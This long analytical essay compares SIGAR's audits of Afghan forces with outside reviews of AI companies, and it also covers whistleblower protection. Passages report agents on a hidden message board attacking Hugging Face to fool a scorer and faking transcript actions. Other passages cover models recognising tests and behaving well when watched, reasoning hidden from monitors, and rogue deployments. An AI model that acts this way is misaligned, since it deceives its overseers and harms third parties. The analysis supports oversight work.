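| Result, 2009 to 2025 | SIGAR's figure |
|---|---|
| Audits, inspections and other oversight reports | Nearly 900 |
| Recommendations | Nearly 1,500 |
| Criminal convictions | 171 |
| Waste, fraud and abuse identified | $26.0 to $29.2 billion |
| Savings, including potential ones | More than $4.6 billion |

The savings equal about 18% of the lower estimate of waste, and about 3% of the $148 billion that Congress appropriated for reconstruction. SIGAR found much of the waste after the money was spent. For example, the United States spent $486 million on 20 transport planes for the Afghan air force, some of which were sold as scrap for six cents a pound. A $355 million power plant was running at less than 1% of its capacity.

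Nobody could check a battalion's ability to fight without foreign help as directly as an inspector can see an idle power plant or an accountant can add up invoices, and SIGAR's record on that question is weaker.

### What SIGAR could not do

After most foreign troops had left, SIGAR's head, John Sopko, told reporters that his agency had never carried out a "full blown assessment" of the Afghan forces. Air & Space Forces Magazine quotes him as saying that the government did not know how well the forces could do their job. Americans were no longer present with most battalions. Sopko said that, at least in public, "I can't give you an answer, and I don't think our military can either."

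SIGAR therefore had to work mostly with figures from the military. It could show that two official numbers conflicted, or that a summary left out hundreds of unassessed units. But comparing documents would not expose a wrong number that every office repeated.

Its warnings also did not change the policy. Aloise said the quarterly reports had shown more and more districts falling to the Taliban, and that "you could predict the future" from them. That is easier to say in hindsight, but other officials had doubts at the time. Carter Malkasian, a former adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told SIGAR that by 2012 very few people thought it was possible to defeat the insurgency and leave the Afghan government in control.

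If Malkasian is right, more audits would have made little difference, because the people in charge already shared SIGAR's doubts. SIGAR could only recommend changes. Congress could have given the findings more force by making funding depend on them, for instance by refusing to buy more vehicles for a police district until the district had trained enough drivers.

### Did validation teams make army ratings more reliable?

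The army's validation teams had the narrower job of examining a unit before it could receive a CM1 rating, partly to make raters in different regions apply the same standard. They noticed problems that the ratings missed. Team members told SIGAR that a battalion sometimes had only as many soldiers present as a company, which is normally a fraction of a battalion.

Top-rated police districts fell in rating much more often than top-rated army units. The police had no validation teams, so this might suggest that validation worked, but SIGAR's figures for all units make that explanation less likely. The table shows how many units fell by at least one grade between February 2009 and January 2010. The right-hand column is SIGAR's totals minus the top-rated units.

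| | Units that had held a CM1 | All other units |
|---|---|---|
| Army | 20 of 51 (39%) | 32 of 86 (37%) |
| Police | 22 of 31 (71%) | 45 of 70 (64%) |

The gap between army and police was 32 percentage points at the top grade and 27 at the lower grades, which nobody validated in either force. Most of the gap therefore probably came from something other than validation, such as the heavier loss of trained people in the police. The comparison is rough, because a unit already at CM4 had no lower grade to fall to.

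Validation may still have kept some weak army units from getting a CM1 rating. To find out, the command would have needed to record how many units the teams rejected and compare the later performance of units that narrowly passed with that of units that narrowly failed.

### Inflated ratings or real decline?

A fall from CM1 can mean that the rating was too high to begin with or that the unit got worse. The recoveries offer a clue. Leaving out the units that had regained their CM1 by January 2010, these ended the year below the top grade:

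9 of 51 army units (18%), but 18 of 31 police districts (58%).

A battalion that loses its best officers and half its trained soldiers is unlikely to recover within months. Many of the army's brief falls may therefore have come from a change of adviser team or a temporary shortage. The police losses look more like real decline. Advisers and officials told SIGAR that trained police left, untrained recruits replaced them, and provincial headquarters took people from the districts. An adviser team in the north wrote that the police "will simply stop doing what we asked them to do" once the advisers left.

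But that remark also suggests that the ratings were inflated. If a district performed well only while advisers were watching, its rating may have correctly described what they saw but still overstated what the district could do alone, which the rating was meant to measure. I think most of the falls in police ratings reflect real decline from ratings that were already too high, though the figures don't allow us to separate decline from inflation precisely.

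The underlying reports could have helped explain why a unit's grade fell. If its attendance, equipment and training had stayed the same, the rater had probably changed the standard, but if attendance had fallen too, the unit had probably declined. SIGAR could not make this comparison for the army because headquarters could not supply a full set of the reports.

The same method works for AI if companies make predictions specific enough to be proven wrong. In 2025 the outside evaluator METR recommended that Anthropic make more predictions about its models' performance. A company could predict in a risk report, for example, that monitors will find fewer than five serious violations in the next three months, and it would have to give the actual number in the following report.

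### Soldiers who existed only on paper

An Afghan commander could list soldiers who had deserted, died or never existed, and keep their pay. In 2010 police advisers told SIGAR that they could not verify personnel reports. The United States later paid for a personnel system that recorded soldiers' biometric data, including fingerprints, and matched each person to an authorised post and a pay record.

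In 2019 the US-led command began taking its totals from that system instead of from the Afghan ministries. In SIGAR's published figures, the reported strength of the Afghan forces fell from about 307,000 in January to about 272,000 in the next count, a drop of roughly 11%. Most of the drop was in the police. The old total had included tens of thousands of people whose existence nobody could confirm from the new records. Some of them were real people who had not yet been enrolled, so the drop is not a count of ghosts.

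The system still could not show whether an enrolled soldier was at his post. In the battalion with 795 soldiers assigned and 469 present, all 795 could have had valid fingerprints on file. The system also depended on Afghan officials to remove people who had left. By 2021 the reported total was back near 300,000, and the command still could not validate it.

AI companies could use a similar check for a similarly narrow purpose. A digital fingerprint of a model's files can prove that the company released the version the evaluators tested, but it can't show whether they tested it well.

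### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) was its first review of an Anthropic risk report. The report covered sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, some of the data behind it and an internal team's criticism of it. METR also sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm.

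One of these concerned the reasoning that a model writes down before it acts. Monitors read this text for signs of bad intentions. If training penalises writing such intentions down, the model may learn to leave them out while still acting on them. Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure on the written reasoning. After METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

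This is the best evidence that the review was useful, because METR's question exposed an error that Anthropic had apparently made in good faith. METR raised 23 issues in an earlier draft of its review and 12 in the final version, some of which were new. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was very low.

METR had less success in checking Anthropic's answers for itself. It got permission to interview employees who had not seen the company's responses, but had interviewed only one by the time it published. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the answers. METR also could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into the newer models.

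METR disagreed more in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered Claude Opus 4.6. It accepted that the risk was very low but not negligible. However, it found several of the supporting claims weak and noted minor misbehavior that Anthropic's tests had missed. METR was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

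A second review concerned the risk that Anthropic's models could automate research and development. Anthropic relied partly on a staff survey, and METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no." METR also thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to show much. It concluded that the evidence was inadequate and that, without other evidence, it would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It agreed in the end because of its own tests and because nobody had reported the model automating a key field. Anthropic planned some changes, but METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* still found the conclusion inadequately supported.

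In both cases, part of METR's confidence came from what happened after the release. That is legitimate evidence about the model, but Anthropic could not have used it to decide whether to release the model.

### Almost a factor of two

In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2," the company's threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two."

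Anthropic's public sentence may have been true, and the company thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. But a reader would have taken "not yet" to mean the threshold was some distance away. An outside reviewer with the private text could see what the shorter version left out.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

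METR based that review on a much deeper investigation. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people at Anthropic for over eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025, but they would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speedup.

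In each of these reviews METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low. The reviews were still useful, because METR also identified a wrong answer, a miscounted survey and a threshold that Anthropic might already have crossed. A board that received only the overall verdict would miss all of these.

### Four companies at once

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and information about how the company used and monitored them. The report therefore covered models that were not on sale, which many reporting laws cover poorly.

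METR asked whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment," a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not have made it hard to shut down. METR expected such deployments to become harder to shut down in the following months. That July, OpenAI's agents organised themselves on a hidden message board and attacked Hugging Face.

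The companies could not veto the report, which was an improvement on some earlier agreements. But any company could have withdrawn silently before it approved the use of its private information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and left. METR also admitted that it had sometimes left out an unflattering claim when it was neither firmly supported nor very relevant, and that it had avoided inviting comparisons between companies. METR needed good relations with the companies to continue its work, and a reader commented below its summary that this need was greater than the companies' need for the evaluation.

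### The outside inquiry into the Hugging Face breach

After the breach, OpenAI invited two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to examine what its agents had done. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe six days of work at OpenAI's offices over three visits. About 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files to the main message board, and about 700 had joined the attack.

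The inquiry found that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool an automated scorer, not to steal the answers to their hacking test, as many people had thought. They had worked out early on how to generate the answers, but they wrongly believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them.

The researchers also showed how to check whether a company has handed over enough data. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, which would overrepresent agents that had taken part in the attack. After the researchers pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the message board, including some from the first set. The researchers then picked 100 messages at random and looked in the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. From this they estimated that they had a little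 over 90% of the board's activity.

They could not read all 1,300 transcripts. Most were extremely long, often many millions of tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. Even if each were only one million tokens, or about 750,000 words, it would take 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Reading them all would take 65,000 hours, or more than 30 years of full-time work.

Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on AI analysts running GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the attackers. These analysts missed a large amount of data in one early chart and invented differences between two datasets. One described an agent's plainly malicious act too mildly. The researchers could not rule out that some analysts had lied. A model from another company could have repeated part of the analysis, although it might have made similar mistakes.

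OpenAI agreed to seven questions about the agents' behavior, but the inquiry excluded the company's safeguards, its handling of the incident and its plans to prevent another. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that the inquiry informed the company's analysis, but the researchers did not see the report before publication or check its claims. Readers therefore still have to rely largely on OpenAI's account of which staff knew about the warnings in May and June.

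Forlini noted that OpenAI had not published the instructions it gave the agents. Wijk and colleagues did not reproduce them either, but they did report that the instructions clearly limited each agent to using one specified weakness in its target.

### Models that recognise a test

A second team can repeat an AI test exactly and still get a misleading result if the model detects that it is being tested. METR suggested in its 2025 review that Claude Opus 4 might have learned to recognise tests without mentioning them in its reasoning, in which case searching the reasoning would not reveal the problem. This was METR's main disagreement with Anthropic about Opus 4.6 in early 2026.

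Suppose that a model misbehaves in 2% of real tasks, but recognises 80% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. Testers would then see misbehavior in only 0.4% of tests. In 200 tests, the chance of seeing none at all would be

0.996²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.45,

or 45%, compared with about 2% if the model could not recognise tests. Repeating the same 200 tests would not remove the bias.

METR suggested measuring how well a model can tell tests from real use, and training a copy of the model to do this as well as possible. If even that copy can't tell the difference, the test results are more trustworthy. Reviewers can also read records of ordinary work, but the agents in the Hugging Face attack tried to falsify theirs. Wijk and colleagues estimated that about 7% of the transcripts contained at least one faked action, though all the fakes they found were small experiments and easy to spot.

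### Who controls what the reviewer publishes

METR's agreements with companies have varied widely, and deeper access has not always allowed it to publish more.

| METR's work | Company's power over the text | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage review, October 2025 | Review before publication | Changed nothing |
| Frontier Risk Report, early 2026 | Redact its own private information, or leave silently | Companies removed some supporting details |
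| Hugging Face inquiry, August 2026 | Redact private information | OpenAI removed some details and limited direct quotes of the agents' reasoning to 30 |
| Summary of Claude Opus 5.5 tests, September 2026 | Review and edit | Anthropic could edit METR's draft, and METR approved the final text |
| Misalignment review, October 2026 | Veto or redact | Anthropic's feedback led to minor changes |
| Research speed assessment, November 2026 | Redact private information | Anthropic removed most of the strongest evidence |

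METR's (2026) summary of Claude Opus 5.5, which appeared in Anthropic's own system card, begins by stating the terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, were free from redactions but had little access, because they worked only from the internal report.

METR's November report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is the hardest case for independent checking. METR said it could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said this information could help competitors move faster, which is a reasonable concern, since METR was studying how Anthropic speeds up its research. METR could say that material had been redacted and list the kinds of evidence it could not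 discuss, but readers have to trust its judgment about what that evidence showed.

A critic responding to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the forum LessWrong went further, writing that the Hugging Face inquiry "cannot be called an independent report in any sense." OpenAI could redact the text, limit access and decline to invite the researchers again. The critic's claim goes too far, because the inquiry published embarrassing findings and disclosed its terms, and METR took no payment for it beyond free use of OpenAI's models. But the critic is right that the inquiry was less independent than SIGAR's work. The Pentagon could delay that work and classify SIGAR's data, but it could not stop SIGAR from coming back.

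Better contracts could fix some of this without a new law. A company could commit to reviews on fixed dates for several years, and agree to let the reviewer say publicly if it withdraws. The reviewer should have an unconditional right to publish its conclusions and to say how much they depend on redacted evidence. A second reviewer, bound to secrecy, could check whether each redaction was necessary. Government evaluators with a legal right of access would not need the company's consent.

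### A worked audit

Suppose a company reports that its model passed 100 safety tests. An auditor picks 20 of the passes at random and retests them, and 4 fail. The estimated share of wrong passes is

4 ÷ 20 = 20%, with a 95% interval of about 6% to 44%.

If the company had promised an error rate below 5%, the audit is strong evidence that it broke the promise. But the interval is too wide to show whether about 10 or about 40 of the 100 passes are wrong.

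A larger sample narrows the range. The table assumes that a fifth of the retests fail each time and that the auditor samples from a very large set of results.

| Passes retested | Failures | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 6% to 44% |
| 60 | 12 | 11% to 32% |
| 200 | 40 | 15% to 26% |

With only 100 results, the auditor can retest the other 80 and get an exact count, which is probably worth the time before a major release. For routine reports, the auditor could start with 20 and retest the rest only if more than one fails.

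Some retest failures may be due to chance instead of bad reporting. If a model gives a safe answer in 90% of attempts at every test, 2 of 20 retests will fail on average, and there is a 13% chance that at least 4 will. The auditor should run each failed test several more times and read the original log. If the log shows that a failure was recorded as a pass, that is much more serious than the model passing once and failing later.

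The auditor should choose the 20 only after the company has submitted all 100 results, so that nobody knows which ones to prepare. It should also retest some reported failures, since retesting only passes can't reveal passes that were wrongly reported as failures. Until someone checks the remaining 80, the summary for the board should list 16 confirmed passes, 4 failures on retest and 80 unconfirmed results.

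## Protecting staff who report bad news

An auditor who draws 20 of 100 test results at random will often miss the one that matters, but the person who ran that test may already know which one it is. If her manager softens her report, she can keep quiet or take it to the board, a regulator or an outside reviewer. Going around her manager gives the organisation a second way to learn about the problem, but she takes most of the risk.

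### The cost of speaking up

When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, putting nearly $2 million of his equity at risk. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In June 2024, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter. They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns, and that whistleblower laws did not help because the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

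Since everyone benefits from a warning, each witness has a reason to wait for somebody else to give it. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose that speaking up costs each witness half of what they would gain from having the problem fixed, and that they decide without consulting one another. In the standard model, the chance that nobody speaks is 25% with two witnesses, but with ten it is

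0.5^(10/9) ≈ 0.46,

or 46%. If the cost falls to a tenth of the gain, the ten witnesses all stay silent only 8% of the time. Real people are less calculating than this, but the model suggests that a company should not rely on having many witnesses if each of them expects to suffer for speaking.

### Daniel Davis and the war in Afghanistan

Lieutenant Colonel Daniel Davis spent a year in Afghanistan with the army's Rapid Equipping Force, travelling more than 9,000 miles and patrolling with troops in Kandahar, Kunar, Kunduz and other provinces. In an essay excerpted at length in The American Conservative's *Afghanistan*, he later wrote that he had sincerely hoped to find the official claims true, but that what he saw "bore no resemblance to rosy official statements."

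Davis published the essay in the Armed Forces Journal in February 2012 and spoke to The New York Times. He had also written two longer reports, one classified and one public. He shared the classified report with several members of the House and Senate, according to emptywheel's *Lt. Col. Daniel Davis' Truth-Telling Continues*, and Rolling Stone published the public one. Carnegie Endowment (2012) quotes his argument in the public report that the deception had probably cost taxpayers hundreds of billions of dollars and had almost certainly prolonged the war.

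Before the essay appeared, Davis told The New York Times, "I'm going to get nuked." His superiors told him they disagreed with him but would take no "adverse action", according to the extract in Common Dreams (2012). An army spokesman declined to discuss Davis and rejected the idea that military leaders had been untruthful. The response was mild, at least at first, but Davis had enlisted in 1985 and had less of a career left to lose than a young captain. Retaliation through a missed promotion would also be harder to detect than a dismissal.

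In *Analyzing Afghanistan* (2012), a letter in Armed Forces Journal, the military analyst Jonathan Schroden objected that Davis had shown a difference of opinion, not deceit. He said that Davis seemed to have left out Helmand province, where much of the main effort was, and that his data were nearly a year old. He also argued that generals owe the plain truth to civilian leaders but not to the public, whom they are expected to inspire. Schroden had publicly criticised the command's assessments, but General John Allen still asked him to help overhaul them. He had just done so, and Allen had signed the resulting report without censoring it.

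Schroden was right that a year of travel cannot reveal what generals believed, and Allen's treatment of him is good evidence that a critic could sometimes be heard inside the reporting chain. But by Schroden's own account, the military owed the truth to civilian decision-makers, and these include Congress. Two months after Davis's essay, Congress still received the Defense Department's overconfident summary of April 2012.

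Davis had little other traceable effect. He bypassed the reporting chain by reaching legislators and newspapers, and he apparently escaped punishment. But none of them had a duty to investigate his claims and answer them. Congress could have asked SIGAR to visit a random sample of the units he described.

### What officials said in confidence

SIGAR's interviews for its studies of the war's lessons were blunter than the official reports. Bob Crowley, an army colonel who advised American commanders in 2013 and 2014, said, "Every data point was altered to present the best picture possible." When The Washington Post sued for the interviews, SIGAR released the names of 62 people and blacked out 366 others, arguing that those it had not named were whistleblowers and informants who might face retaliation.

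Confidentiality was probably not the only reason for the candour. Many of the officials had left their posts and knew by then how their policies had turned out. The officers who spoke to Wong and Gerras are better evidence of its effect, because they went from denials to examples within a single discussion, which neither hindsight nor retirement can explain. The court case also shows that the law limits what a promise of confidentiality can protect, since the interviews became public even though most of the names stayed secret.

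A company can protect its staff more reliably if it never learns what each person has seen. Suppose it asks 200 employees whether they have seen a safety result softened in the past year. Each tosses a coin in private, answers "yes" on heads whatever the truth, and answers honestly on tails. If 120 say yes, about 100 of them did so because of the coin. The other 20 came from the roughly 100 people who answered honestly, which suggests that about 20% of staff have seen a result softened. Only about a third of the people who said yes would have seen one, so a "yes" doesn't reveal whether a particular person did. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval of about 6% to 34%, and a board can learn from the survey that it has a problem but not where.

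### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during the outside inquiry into the Hugging Face breach, and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's own investigation. OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

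Korbak, Wang and Balesni answered on 8 October in a four-page letter to the Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they denied exceeding their job mandates and gave separate accounts of what each had done.

They wrote that Korbak had made every effort to follow OpenAI's policies, but that the company was still developing its rules for such an investigation while it was under way. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable to monitors. He had checked with his managers, discussed the work with board members and executives, and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. Wang had been given access to an executive's email for recruiting, and the IT department had failed to remove that access when she asked. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she reported it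 within minutes.

OpenAI replied publicly the next day, and the two sides still disagree on the main points.

| Question | OpenAI | The researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Did they break the rules? | Yes, an investigation found violations of "clear policies" | No, they followed the rules and working norms of the time |
| Did contact with METR matter? | It has not linked the firings to METR | Korbak says OpenAI told him orally that this was the reason |
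| Did OpenAI fire them for raising safety concerns? | No | Balesni believes it fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests |

The policies may have been clear in general but still left Korbak guessing about what he could tell METR, and the public evidence does not settle whether they did. OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it has not published the specific violations. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. Joshua Achiam, who had left his post as OpenAI's chief futurist in July, said safety researchers should not have unlimited freedom to reveal technical secrets, but that the type of information mattered a great deal in judging such a drastic step.

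The researchers also denied leaking to The Information, which published an article on 1 September about a technique behind OpenAI's Astra models that could make them harder to monitor. They said the leak had undermined their attempt to get companies to agree on limits for such designs.

Their claim that former colleagues are now afraid to speak is plausible, but they have a grievance, and nobody has published a survey of the staff. Still, whoever is right about the rules, an employee who learns that three colleagues lost their jobs over outside contacts, but not which contacts, will probably avoid all outside contacts.

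OpenAI had faced a similar dispute before. In 2024 it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and another researcher for alleged leaks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. By Aschenbrenner's account, summarised in *OpenAI 8 The Right to Warn*, he had earlier sent the board a memo about weak security, and the company had admonished him for it. If his account is accurate, he could reach the board but could not do so safely.

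### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI at about the same time, though no report has linked his departure to the dismissals. In his three and a half years there, he had led the drafting of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches of its most advanced models. He explained his decision in The Atlantic on 3 October.

Robinson objected to OpenAI's way of working more than to any one decision. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI had thrived by trial and error, finding problems and then improving its guardrails. He argued that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures were growing as the models became more capable. He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, where slow planning and layers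 of backup keep a single human mistake from causing a disaster. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote, as quoted in Constantin's *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring.

The Hugging Face breach supports Robinson's point about backup. On 27 June the on-call staff's advice was enough to keep a hacking test running, and no second group had to agree. Some failures will only show up in use. A defender of trial and error could argue that nuclear engineers know most of the failures they have to prevent, whereas nobody at OpenAI had planned for agents that ran their own message board. That is a good argument for small trials that the company can stop and reverse, but a weak one for tests that can damage other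 people's servers.

Some online commenters wanted anyone who leaves a company like OpenAI for reasons of conscience to disclose how much stock they had sold. The money has no bearing on whether Robinson is right about backup, but it may affect who speaks, because an employee with savings can afford to resign and a new one often can't. If a company hears frank criticism mainly from people who are leaving, it hears it too late for them to help.

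### What the law protects

California's SB 53 protects some AI employees from retaliation, but it probably would not cover Korbak's conversations with METR. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, whom Nolan quotes, wrote on X that California law protects people who raise a concern with the government or inside their company, but not those who take it to private third parties or the press. He did not think the law should protect disclosures to outside safety groups, though he withheld judgment on whether OpenAI had acted rightly.

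The table compares SB 53 with the EU's whistleblower directive and with the main federal proposal, Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act.

| | SB 53 | EU directive | Federal proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, contractors, trainees, job applicants and former staff | AI employees; a version attached to the defence bill adds contractors |
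| What they may report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | A "substantial and specific" danger to the public or national security, or a breach of law |
| To whom | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers, or colleagues who can investigate | An internal channel or a public authority, and in some cases the public | The government or the employer |

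Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed the group that SB 53 protects. An engineer who maintains servers and happens to find agents exchanging messages may not count as responsible for addressing safety risks under SB 53. She would then have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of illegal acts. SB 53 also requires the danger to come from what it defines as a catastrophic risk, which is a very high threshold.

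SB 53 is stronger on what happens after a warning. A large developer must run an internal channel for anonymous warnings, send monthly updates to each person who uses it, and report the warnings to its officers and directors every quarter. If an employee shows that a protected warning contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway.

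That link is hard to show. Sayidali and colleagues describe a safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company said the firing was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a colleague. She denies the accusation, and an outsider cannot tell which account is true.

The EU directive protects more people than SB 53 does. It also lets them go public, which SB 53 does not, if they reported to an authority and nobody took appropriate action in time, or if the public faces an imminent danger. Whoever receives a report has seven days to acknowledge it and normally three months to give feedback. But the directive covers only breaches of law, which leaves out some serious dangers. It also works through the laws of the member states, so it may do little for someone fired in San Francisco.

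Grassley's bill would fill much of the American gap, because it would let employees report a danger even if it was neither illegal nor catastrophic. Grassley introduced it in May 2025, and in June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. By late August Congress had passed neither. An Anthropic researcher's resignation may have influenced legislators more than the bill has. In September, senators were negotiating a separate AI safety bill motivated largely by the resignation, according to Semafor's sources, cited in LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

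### Confidentiality and the freedom to warn

Outside testing depends on confidentiality. METR could read Anthropic's unredacted risk reports because Anthropic trusted it not to reveal the secrets in them. If any employee could pass any document to any safety group, companies would probably show their own staff less and give fewer outside reviewers access. The leak about Astra also suggests that disclosure can harm safety work, if the three researchers are right about its effect on their negotiations.

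A company that alone decides what counts as confidential can use the label to stop a warning, as the Pentagon did with whole categories of Afghan data. Sometimes the confidential information is also the danger that staff need to report. For example, an employee who fears that a new design will hide a model's reasoning cannot explain why without describing the design.

Davis's handling of classified material offers a partial answer. He kept it out of his public account and gave it only to legislators who had clearance to read it. Secrecy limited who could hear the details, but did not stop him from giving the warning. For an AI company, the equivalent readers are the board's safety committee, a regulator with secure systems, and an outside evaluator if its contract covers the subject. An employee can tell the press that they think the tests were inadequate without revealing the model's design.

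### Countermeasures

OpenAI's dispute with the three researchers is a strong argument for a written list of what staff may share and with whom. In their letter, the researchers asked for clear rules on working with outside groups. The list below is a proposal.

| Information | Board committee or regulator | Evaluator under contract | Press |
|---|---|---|---|
| An employee's opinion of the safety work | Yes | Yes | Yes, without confidential details |
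| Test results and incident logs | Yes | Yes, for the models it reviews | Only once published |
| Model designs and training methods | Yes, by a secure route | With written approval | No |
| Private user data and unfixed security holes | Only the part needed to explain the danger | With written approval | No |

No list can cover everything, so a named person should answer questions about the list within two working days. If that person misses the deadline, the question should go to the committee. With this rule in place, both Korbak and OpenAI could have pointed to a written answer.

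Staff should be able to send warnings to the board without going through executives. An outside lawyer or an ombudsman could receive the warnings, provided that the committee hires and pays them and only the committee can dismiss them. The company should also state in every employment contract that sending a safety concern to the committee never breaches confidentiality. Without that promise, an employee in Aschenbrenner's position would still have to guess what might happen to them for warning the board.

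Someone should acknowledge each concern within two days and give a reasoned answer within 14 days, rather than the EU's three-month limit. A model can go from testing to release in a few weeks, so an answer that takes three months could arrive long after the decision. Warnings about a running test should fall under the 30-minute rule instead. Staff should be free to go to a regulator at any time, even before the deadline.

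The committee should record every concern, who decided it, and what happened to the person who raised it. A pattern of dismissals can prove retaliation, which a single dismissal rarely does. Suppose that 10% of a company's staff leave each year, and that 10 of the 40 people who raised concerns left within a year. If they were no more likely to leave than anyone else, the chance of 10 or more departures would be about 0.5%. This would not prove that managers had pushed them out, because unhappy people may both complain more and leave more, but it would give the committee reason to interview all ten in confidence, without the company's lawyers present.
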